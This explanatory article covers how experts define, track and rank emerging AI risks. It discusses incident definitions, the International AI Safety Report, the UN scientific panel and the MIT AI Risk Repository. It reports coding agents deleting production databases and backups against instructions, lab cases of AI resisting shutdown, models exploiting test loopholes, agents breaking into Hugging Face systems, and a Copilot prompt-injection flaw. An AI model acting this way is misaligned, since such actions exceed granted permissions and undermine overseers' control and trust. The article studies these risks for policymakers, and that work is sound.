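# Emerging AI risks: how experts identify them and how policymakers can track and rank them

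## What an emerging AI risk is and why the list is hard to manage

An emerging AI risk is a possible harm from artificial intelligence that is new or newly plausible, and for which evidence is still limited. Scientific panels, government agencies, companies and academic groups all publish warnings about these risks, and the combined list now has well over a thousand entries. Most of the recent warnings concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

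Many of these models now also run AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to plan and carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the United Nations set up in 2025, calls agents a "step change" for governance. An agent can act on its own mistake, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it.

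### The basic terms, using one deleted database

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In the public monitor of such events run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer records.

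Before 24 April, PocketOS already had an agent with the power to delete the data and the backups together. That agent was a hazard, which is something that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. If the cloud provider had asked for a human's approval and an engineer had refused, the result would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based advisory body, notes in its *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) that the term comes from aviation, where investigators study sequences of events that stopped short of an accident. PocketOS instead had an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm.

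The OECD's definition of an incident is more exact. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
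- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, so PocketOS qualifies although nobody was hurt. In the same paper, a hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms, including a near miss. Keeping near misses separate from other hazards is practical because a near miss has a date and a sequence of causes that someone can investigate, while another hazard may be just a permission setting that nobody has looked at.

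Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. OECD's *Name it to tame it* treats it as one of several dimensions of harm, along with the type of harm, how many people and places it reaches, and whether it is reversible. Risk combines severity with probability. If a hospital gave the same agent the same power over patient records, the chance of a mistaken deletion might not change, but the risk would be much greater.

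These definitions are harder to apply than they look. In August 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have let attackers extract users' data. Security researchers had found the flaw, and Microsoft had fixed it. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) classes the flaw as an incident because it showed "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". But a direct pathway to harm is a hazard under the OECD's own definition, and the entry doesn't identify anyone whose data attackers took. Anyone who counts incidents to find out whether AI harms are rising has to decide whether to include cases like this.

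### What makes a risk "emerging"

IRGC defines emerging risks as "new risks or familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions". It sees no sharp line between emerging and familiar risks. A risk gradually becomes familiar as people learn how it behaves and how to manage it, and one manager may know it while another does not. For example, experienced database engineers know the risk of accidental deletion well, but it may be new to a small firm that has just handed its database work to an AI agent.

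*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines emerging risks differently, by how advanced the technology is. They are risks that arise "at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities". Some have already caused documented harm, and others are uncertain but could be severe. This definition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered and which had not gone away by 2026. Before concluding from two lists that a risk has appeared or disappeared, it is worth checking whether the definition changed.

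Under either definition, the label covers at least three different situations.

Sometimes the harm is entirely new. The UN panel warns that when several agents adapt to one another, they may miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, and that tests of one agent at a time cannot detect this. For example, PocketOS's agent might one day deal with another agent at the cloud provider, and the two could do damage together even if each had passed its own safety tests. Nobody has statistics on harms like this, so the first step is to establish whether and how they can happen outside a laboratory.

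More often, AI makes an existing harm easier to commit or more widespread. Sexual abuse images of children existed long before AI, and so did laws against them. The UN panel cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. It also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. Governments usually already have an agency in charge of such harms. They need to know how much AI has added, but the evidence on that is thin. Bengio and colleagues find it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

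Researchers have also now observed some harms that they predicted long ago, such as AI systems breaking their operators' instructions while pursuing a task. The UN panel reports that evidence of agents doing so "is accumulating", and that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outside the laboratory, Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test. The report relies on social media posts by the user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, and the agent's later "admission" is generated text that may not describe what caused the deletion.

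It is hard to judge whether an observed incident is an example of a predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. PocketOS's 30-hour outage falls far short of that. The case arguably belongs with the old harms, since people accidentally deleted databases before there were agents, but it also partly resembles the predicted ones because the agent reportedly confessed to breaking its rules.

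### The evidence dilemma

Governments have been asking scientists for help with these questions since 2023. The main dates are:

- **November 2023:** Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, ask for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI.
- **January 2025:** The first *International AI Safety Report* comes out, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- **26 August 2025:** The resolution UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates the UN panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
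- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* comes out, with its narrower scope.
- **1 July 2026:** The UN panel releases its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". The UN panel writes that policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, yet "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late".

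Bengio and colleagues describe two possible mistakes, making a bad rule early and making a good rule late, but the UN panel's sentence mentions only lateness. A minister who read only the panel's sentence might conclude that earlier is always better, even though an early rule may turn out to be useless and hard to repeal.

Evidence about AI lags behind the technology because a careful review takes months to write and check, and AI systems improve quickly in that time. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace holds for a year, the tasks will become roughly three to eight times as long. The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues draws on evidence published before December 2025, so an official who consults it in December 2026 would be reading about agents much weaker than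 the ones companies are installing by then.

The two database deletions show the dilemma on a small scale. In July 2025, an official considering limits on what agents may delete could have cited the Replit case, which was one man's account of one experiment. By the end of April 2026 there was a second case, which affected real customers, but PocketOS had already lost its data. We still can't calculate a rate from two cases, because nobody knows how many companies gave agents similar access over those nine months and had no trouble.

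The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests responses that include tests that keep pace with the models, monitoring of AI systems after release, and larger incident databases. These would all provide evidence sooner, but policymakers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. That depends partly on how much harm a society is willing to risk while it waits.

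### Four jobs that "tracking" can mean

When officials say they are tracking an AI risk, they may mean that someone has spotted it, recorded it, ranked it against other risks, or been assigned to deal with it. These are separate jobs, and evidence that helps with one can be nearly useless for another.

| Job | Evidence that helps most | Evidence that helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a risk | Experiments, expert reviews, near misses | Records of incidents, which start only after harm |
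| Recording it | Risk catalogues for possible harms, incident databases for actual ones | Forecasts, which usually start from a list of risks that someone has already drawn up |
| Ranking it | Surveys and forecasts for likelihood, incident records for severity | Risk catalogues, which put risks in no order |
| Assigning someone to act | Case histories of earlier responses | Experiments, which can reveal a danger but not who should deal with it |

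Spotting a risk means noticing that a harm is possible, preferably before it happens. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security announced a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose company data without the user clicking on anything. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no attacker had reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Because the flaw was spotted before any reported harm, an incident database limited to actual harm would have no entry for it.

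Recording means writing the risk or event down in a form that others can find and compare. Shared definitions matter most at this step. Recording an event does not prevent it from happening again. The national press covered the Replit deletion in July 2025, but nine months later PocketOS's agent could still wipe out the company's backups.

Ranking requires some view of both likelihood and severity. The PocketOS entry is useful for judging severity but provides almost no information about likelihood, because the monitor has no count of the agents that caused no harm. IRGC warns that focusing on likelihood or impact can mislead in the early stages, when the uncertainty is too great for the usual methods. But it also concedes that nobody can filter a long list without assuming some form of likelihood. A government therefore has to rank emerging risks using numbers it has good reason to distrust,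 or find a way to plan without them.

Assigning a risk means naming a person or agency that has to act on it, ideally once a trigger (a condition fixed in advance) is met. Assignment is the main difference between a risk catalogue, a structured list without a ranking, and a risk register, which Bengio and colleagues define as a repository of risks together with "their prioritisation, owners, and mitigation plans". IRGC recommends a "conductor", one person who coordinates everyone involved in assessing and managing an emerging risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the action that follows a report as a separate design choice from which incidents people must report. The expert panels cannot assign risks for governments. The UN General Assembly asked its panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio's team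 makes no specific policy recommendations.

The list also keeps growing partly because risks are recorded without being assigned an owner. According to IRGC, a risk can leave a watch list when it becomes familiar enough for routine management, when someone judges it tolerable, or when it disappears. In each case, someone with authority has to decide to remove it, and a risk without an owner has no one to make that decision. Meanwhile, adding a risk takes only a plausible argument.

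The PocketOS case shows how hard it can be to decide who owns a risk. PocketOS gave the agent its access, Cursor's maker built the agent, Anthropic trained the model, and the cloud provider, Railway, carried out the deletion after a single call. Any of the four could plausibly have added a safeguard. The UN panel wants rules on liability and incident reporting to consider who had operational control, because agents can cause harm with no identifiable human in the loop. Until a law or contract makes one of the four responsible, each can reasonably expect another to fix the problem.

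## Reviews by international expert panels

Expert panels mostly review published research rather than run new experiments. They judge how far to trust it and summarize it for policymakers. The two international bodies that do this for AI in general are Yoshua Bengio's team, which writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN's scientific panel. Their reports are useful for finding out which warnings are supported by research, but much less useful for deciding which to address first.

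### How a panel turns research into a warning

A review starts when someone with authority requests it and limits what it may cover. For example, the General Assembly's resolution confines the UN panel to non-military matters, so the panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technology. These omissions don't mean that the experts were unworried about those risks.

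Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one person to an advisory panel for the second edition of the Safety Report, according to Bengio and colleagues. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although American companies develop many of the leading models. The UN General Assembly appoints all 40 members of the UN panel for three years, from all five of the UN's regional groups. Two members come from the United States and two from China. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government.

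In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why this step is delicate. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke argues that institutions that lose this balance also lose their authority. Governments can easily dismiss the findings if they have no say over the experts, but if they have too much say, they can pick experts who will agree with them.

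Drafting takes up most of the time. Bengio's advisers planned the second edition from February to July 2025, and a team of over 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists read early drafts. The combined draft then went to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know their own systems best, but they also have an interest in how the report describes them.

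The UN panel worked much faster. It first met in March 2026 and had a report ready in three months, after one three-day in-person meeting and over 60 online meetings. It left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

Government nominees can comment on the Safety Report but can't veto anything in it. Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' role as "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to accept. The UN panel also had full discretion over its text. By contrast, the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Without that step, governments can't delete awkward sentences, but they also haven't committed themselves to the findings.

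The writers also have to decide how to express their certainty, and details can be lost in the process. The Safety Report's chapter on AI-generated content cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. The executive summary omits this figure and says only that systematic data is limited. That is fair, since one survey isn't systematic data, but an official who reads only the summary won't learn that anyone has tried to measure the problem.

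The summary also expresses probability in ordinary words. It says that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Bengio's summary gives no number, so one minister might read "likely" as 55% and another as 90%.

Finally, the panel publishes its report, usually in time for a diplomatic meeting. The second Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India later that month, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UN panel's report came out days before a meeting in Geneva. Evidence that arrives after the deadline has to wait for the next edition, unless the panel has a quicker way to publish.

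### What the Safety Report considers established

The first edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors, and the second had more than 100. The second edition covers eight emerging risks in three groups: malicious use, where people use AI to do harm; malfunctions, where the AI itself fails; and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The table summarises what Bengio and colleagues say about each risk.

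| Group | Risk | What the evidence shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | People use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images | How common and severe the harm is |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI can change people's beliefs in experiments | How well this works outside experiments |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked attackers use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
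| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions | How far material barriers still hold attackers back |
| Malfunctions | Reliability | AI makes up information and writes faulty code | How well test results predict failures in real use |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Whether AI will become capable enough to escape control |
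| Systemic risks | Labour market | No effect on overall employment so far, but signs of weaker demand for some early-career workers | How many jobs AI will eventually replace or create |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking | How far this affects people's ability to make informed choices |

Experts can establish that a risk exists without knowing how large it is. Bengio and colleagues find "robust empirical evidence" that AI-generated media causes harm, but this evidence doesn't show how often. For other risks, especially those from future AI systems, their report relies on modeling, laboratory studies and theory.

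The best-documented risks aren't necessarily the worst ones. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government that ranked risks by how well documented they were would have put this one near the bottom of its list.

Between the two editions, the team published two shorter updates. The first, on new AI capabilities and what they mean for risk, came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the department's *Second key update* (2025). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the reason for the updates in the title of an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

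The narrower format suits specific findings. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time, given 10 attempts. That number is useful to a regulator, partly because it suggests that a company which tests each attack only once will overestimate how safe its model is.

### The UN panel's wider scope

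The UN panel's first report covers much more ground. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- effects on security, wider systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and the information people rely on
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
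- how people manage and govern AI, and how reliable it is

The panel's report covers subjects that the second Safety Report dropped, such as bias, privacy and the environment, but the panel says it covers only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. This selection is a rough ranking, although the panel doesn't score them. A risk may be missing because the panel thought it minor, had no mandate to cover it, or ran out of time.

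The panel's list of evidence gaps may be more useful to a ministry than its findings, because it suggests what research to pay for. The UN panel gives seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for whole economies
- what AI will do to the labour market
- how far AI increases the danger that non-state groups will misuse biology and chemistry, including to cause a pandemic
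- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
- what effects the global AI supply chain has, from mining to disposal
- how well existing governance instruments work
- how AI affects individuals and societies over time

On the sixth gap, the panel counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that they rarely include measurement of real-world effectiveness. Policymakers who know which risk to tackle may therefore have little evidence about which rule would reduce it.

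An international panel can also show where evidence from one country would mislead policymakers in another. The panel reports that American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data shows almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour minister who had read only the American study might expect a similar fall at home. Most countries have little evidence of their own, as the research comes largely from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. The panel warns that policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

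The report also shows some signs of haste. Its executive summary says that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", while the economics chapter says that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives a different date and omits the country, so a finding about one economy seems to apply to the whole world. Officials should check a number in the chapter, and preferably in the original study, before quoting it.

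### A faster format: the September brief

On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its first thematic brief (a short report on a single subject). The brief covers AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was training and testing the agents. Their activity lasted from May to July, so the panel published the brief only about two months after it ended. According to its web page, the brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research.

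Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel adds that stopping the agents this time does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable ones.

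The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and the panel says this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief makes no recommendations, but describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider.

This conclusion differs from that of Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in February that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". AI had improved since then and there was a new incident to study, but the definition of loss of control had also changed. The February definition required that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the September one required that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Since people did stop the agents, the break-in would not meet the February definition, but it might well meet the September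 one. Comparing the two statements is therefore a poor way to measure how much the risk grew, though the break-in is still good evidence that agents can act against instructions outside a laboratory.

Speed has other drawbacks. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", to be updated later. The press release also used stronger language than the web page, with the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a news report from the UN's news service, turned this into a warning that "current firewalls" were unravelling. A firewall is a particular security tool that filters network traffic, so an official who read only the news would have come away with a technical claim that the press release did not make.

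### Personal warnings in September 2026

Individuals also issued their own warnings that month. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported both statements. Leaders of several AI companies had also publicly supported slowing down AI development. Chatbot subscribers sued four companies over this on 18 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026).

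Warnings like these can come out in a day and can be blunter than a text that 40 people have to accept. Hubinger gave a probability, which the UN panel declined to do in its brief that month. But no reviewer had to agree with his estimate, and another well-informed researcher might give a very different one. A government would be mistaken to put "above 10%" in its risk register as if it were a measurement.

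Personal warnings can still contain information that panels lack. The UN panel says that developers keep most knowledge of their systems to themselves, and that government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share. A departing employee may have seen information that the company did not share. A sensible response is to ask what the person saw and whether someone else can check it. If the person describes a particular test result, a regulator can ask the company for it. If the warning is a general judgement about where AI is heading, a government can weigh it as one expert's opinion among others.

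Panel members also make personal statements. When the UN panel released its July report, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, as warning that the risks are "too high" and that the forces behind AI's progress won't deliver its benefits. In the report itself, the panel promises a "balanced" analysis, without undue optimism or pessimism. Ressa may be right, but her warning is one co-chair's view, and the news coverage placed it right next to the findings of all 40 members.

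### Objections to the panels

Critics worry that consensus hides dissent. Forty people can agree on a text by choosing wording that nobody objects to, and readers can't see what they left out. The UN panel says that its members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral [presumably unanimous], agreement" and that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't say which points members rejected or how many members rejected them.

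The UN's scientific panel agreed to define AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this wording obscures the role of the people who design AI, compared with earlier OECD and EU definitions, and that policies based on the panel's report will also overlook them. A definition that leaves out developers makes it easier to forget them when assigning responsibility for acting on a risk.

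But the criticism applies more to the definition than to the rest of the report. Elsewhere, the panel says that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio also approvingly quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The panel also reports some disagreements, such as economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which full automation raises output about tenfold. With little extra work, the panel could also publish how many members disagreed with each main finding and why.

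Another objection is that Bengio's views could shape what look like two separate assessments. He chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is the scientific director of LawZero, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. There are some protections against this. The Safety Report's writers had joint discretion over its content, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The UN panel elected its co-chairs, and Bengio shares the role with Ressa.

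Bengio is not the only person who worked on both reviews. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the UN panel and were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma, so the two bodies did not identify that problem independently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) shares contributors with the Safety Report too. Four of the 14 members of its steering committee, including Bengio, and two of its three lead writers also worked on the second Safety Report.

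This doesn't make the findings wrong, and some overlap is hard to avoid because relatively few people have the expertise and time for such work. But agreement among the three documents should count for less than three independent findings would. A ministry that wants an independent second opinion could ask researchers who worked on none of the documents to check the original studies behind a claim.

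Annual reports also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and by July the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027. Key updates and thematic briefs partly solve this problem, but only for the subjects the panels choose, so officials have to guess whether everything else is still true.

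A report's statements about what AI can't do become outdated first, since one new model can disprove them. Statements about missing data tend to stay accurate for longer, because a better model doesn't improve crime statistics. So in December 2026, the February report is still a reasonable guide to how poor the data on deepfake abuse is, but not to what agents can do.

For a government, the most serious objection to an unranked list is that it leaves ministers to decide which risks to put first. Bengio and colleagues say that governments started the Safety Report so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", but the report does not score its eight risks on either. It sorts them into three groups by how harm comes about, which doesn't show which risks should take priority. A minister with money for one new programme can't tell from the report whether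 to spend it on countering deepfake abuse or biological weapons.

The panels can reasonably reply that ranking those two risks requires deciding how many cases of abuse matter as much as a small chance of a pandemic. That is partly a question of values, and scientists have no special authority to settle it for a country. The UN panel is also mandated not to prescribe policy. And for many of the risks, there is no reliable estimate of likelihood.

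This reply justifies leaving the final ranking to governments, but not saying so little about the size of each risk. A panel could give a range for how many people a harm might affect, or say which of two risks its members consider more likely, without recommending a response. Until the panels do this, ministers can at least use the reports to see what kind of decision each risk requires. Deepfake abuse has known victims and is often already illegal, so a government can enforce the law now while it collects better data. For biological weapons, waiting for better data could mean waiting for an attack, so a government has to decide how much to spend on the risk before anyone can measure it.

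## Catalogues built from published risk lists

The main example of a risk catalogue is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a free online database of warnings that others have published. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain it. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*).

That total is closer to a count of headings in published risk lists than a count of dangers, so it can rise even if AI hasn't changed.

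### How a published warning becomes an entry

The team began by searching Scopus (a database of academic papers) and seven preprint sites on 4 April 2024 for documents that propose a classification of AI risks across several industries and places. They excluded documents that were not in English, covered only one industry or type of risk (even a thorough list of risks from AI in hospitals), or merely discussed someone else's classification.

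Searches and early suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from their choices and shows them the most promising records first. They stopped after meeting several conditions, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, and left 9,343 records unread. This method saves a lot of work but relies on the software's ranking. During screening, a paper the team already knew was important was several thousand places down the queue. The reviewers switched to a different model, which ranked it in the top two places. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

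Later additions came from recommendations by experts, authors and users of the website. The team accepted 22 of 44 suggested documents up to March 2025, but only 9 of 78 from then until December 2025. The acceptance rate may have fallen because few suitable documents were left, or because more people were suggesting unsuitable ones. Including nine early suggestions, 40 of the 74 documents in the database came from recommendations, so a good list by little-known authors could easily be missing.

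One reviewer then copies each risk into a spreadsheet in its original wording, recording categories and subcategories as separate risks. For example, the heading "privacy risks" and the subheading "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" become two entries. Each entry includes quotes and page numbers so that readers can check it, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. Because the reviewer keeps the original wording, three descriptions of the same danger remain three entries.

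### Sorting by cause and by subject

The team sorts the entries in two ways. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after release. Each of these three categories also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases, which makes 27 possible combinations.

In the 2026 version, reviewers attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. But they coded each risk by its wording and did not work out who was responsible. If a document says "the model generates" biased text, the risk is coded as caused by AI, even if its authors blame the developers. Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use training requirements for human-caused risks and technical standards for AI-caused ones. Doing so without rereading the entries would be a mistake, because the same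 problem could be coded either way depending on its wording.

The classification by subject has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team started with Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 classification of language-model risks, which had six areas, and changed it whenever entries didn't fit. The percentages below come from the April 2025 revision of the study's preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), which covered 65 documents.

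| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 71% |
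| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human autonomy | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 75% |

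Many risks belong in several subdomains, but a reviewer assigns each entry only to the most relevant one. Another researcher might reasonably choose differently, and Slattery and colleagues haven't tested how often people outside the team would agree with their codes.

### What the growth measures

The first version, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), had 777 risks. The total has more than doubled since then, while the number of subdomains has risen by one.

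| Version | Documents | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The December 2024 figures come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The April 2025 update added the multi-agent risks subdomain, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. The firm's summary attributes 22 new documents to that update, but 13 of them were added in December 2024. The count of 1,725 is the latest, since the initiative lists no repository update after December 2025.

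Some of the published figures don't add up. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories in December 2025, but the total rose by only 113, to 1,725. That total also includes 87 entries that the team excluded from its classification by cause because they didn't fit its definition of a risk. One was "governance - regulation", with no explanation of how regulation would cause harm.

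At least four things could explain the growth: new dangers, newly added documents, finer splitting of the same dangers, and repetition.

The new subdomain is the clearest sign of new dangers, since it covers the failures between agents that the UN panel also warned about. But counting subdomains can miss new dangers because the older subdomains are broad. For example, "lack of capability or robustness" would cover almost any kind of AI failure, including a coding agent deleting a company's backups, as in the PocketOS case.

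Documents newly added to a catalogue aren't always recent. Five of the nine that the team added in December 2025 date from 2023 or 2024. One of these is a discussion paper that the British government wrote for the Bletchley summit in November 2023, so its warnings were already two years old when they increased the catalogue's count.

Much of the growth probably comes from splitting, with some authors dividing their subject much more finely than others. The April 2025 and December 2025 updates each added nine documents, but the first added about 600 risks and the second only 113. It's unlikely that five times as many dangers appeared in the first period.

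Repetition is harder to measure, but it clearly happens. The database includes two classifications by Weidinger and colleagues, published in 2021 and 2022, that cover the same 13 subdomains.

The published totals don't show how many of the 948 risks added since August 2024 are new dangers. To find out, someone would have to group the entries that describe the same danger, then find the earliest document in each group. A government therefore can't use the growth from 777 to 1,725 as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

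### One delusion, four entries

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages, and the chatbot agrees. A document that describes this as "a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion" would add one entry. The reviewer might file it under overreliance, since the team's description of that subdomain includes someone in a mental health crisis who asks an AI for therapy. The reviewer could also reasonably choose false information, whose description mentions training that encourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

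Another document might describe the same conversation as four risks. The table shows how a reviewer could plausibly code them, using the most common causes for each subdomain in the April 2025 version.

| Wording in the document | Subdomain | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encourages a user to act on a delusion | Toxic content | AI, intent unclear, after release |
| The chatbot confirms a false belief | False or misleading information | AI, unintended, after release |
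| The user trusts the chatbot more than his doctor | Overreliance and unsafe use | Human, unintended, after release |
| The chatbot can persuade people of irrational things | Dangerous capabilities | AI, intended, timing unclear |

The catalogue now has four entries instead of one, or five if the document puts them under a heading such as "psychological harms". If three later documents adapt the same four risks for their own classifications, the catalogue will have at least 16 entries, even though the number of people with delusions hasn't changed.

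Keeping the four entries separate can still be useful if they lead to different actions. A company might respond to the first with a content filter, to the second by changing how it trains the model, to the third by reminding users to see a doctor, and to the fourth by testing how persuasive the model is before release. But the entries shouldn't count as four dangers when someone compares one year's list with the next.

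### Why frequent mention isn't importance

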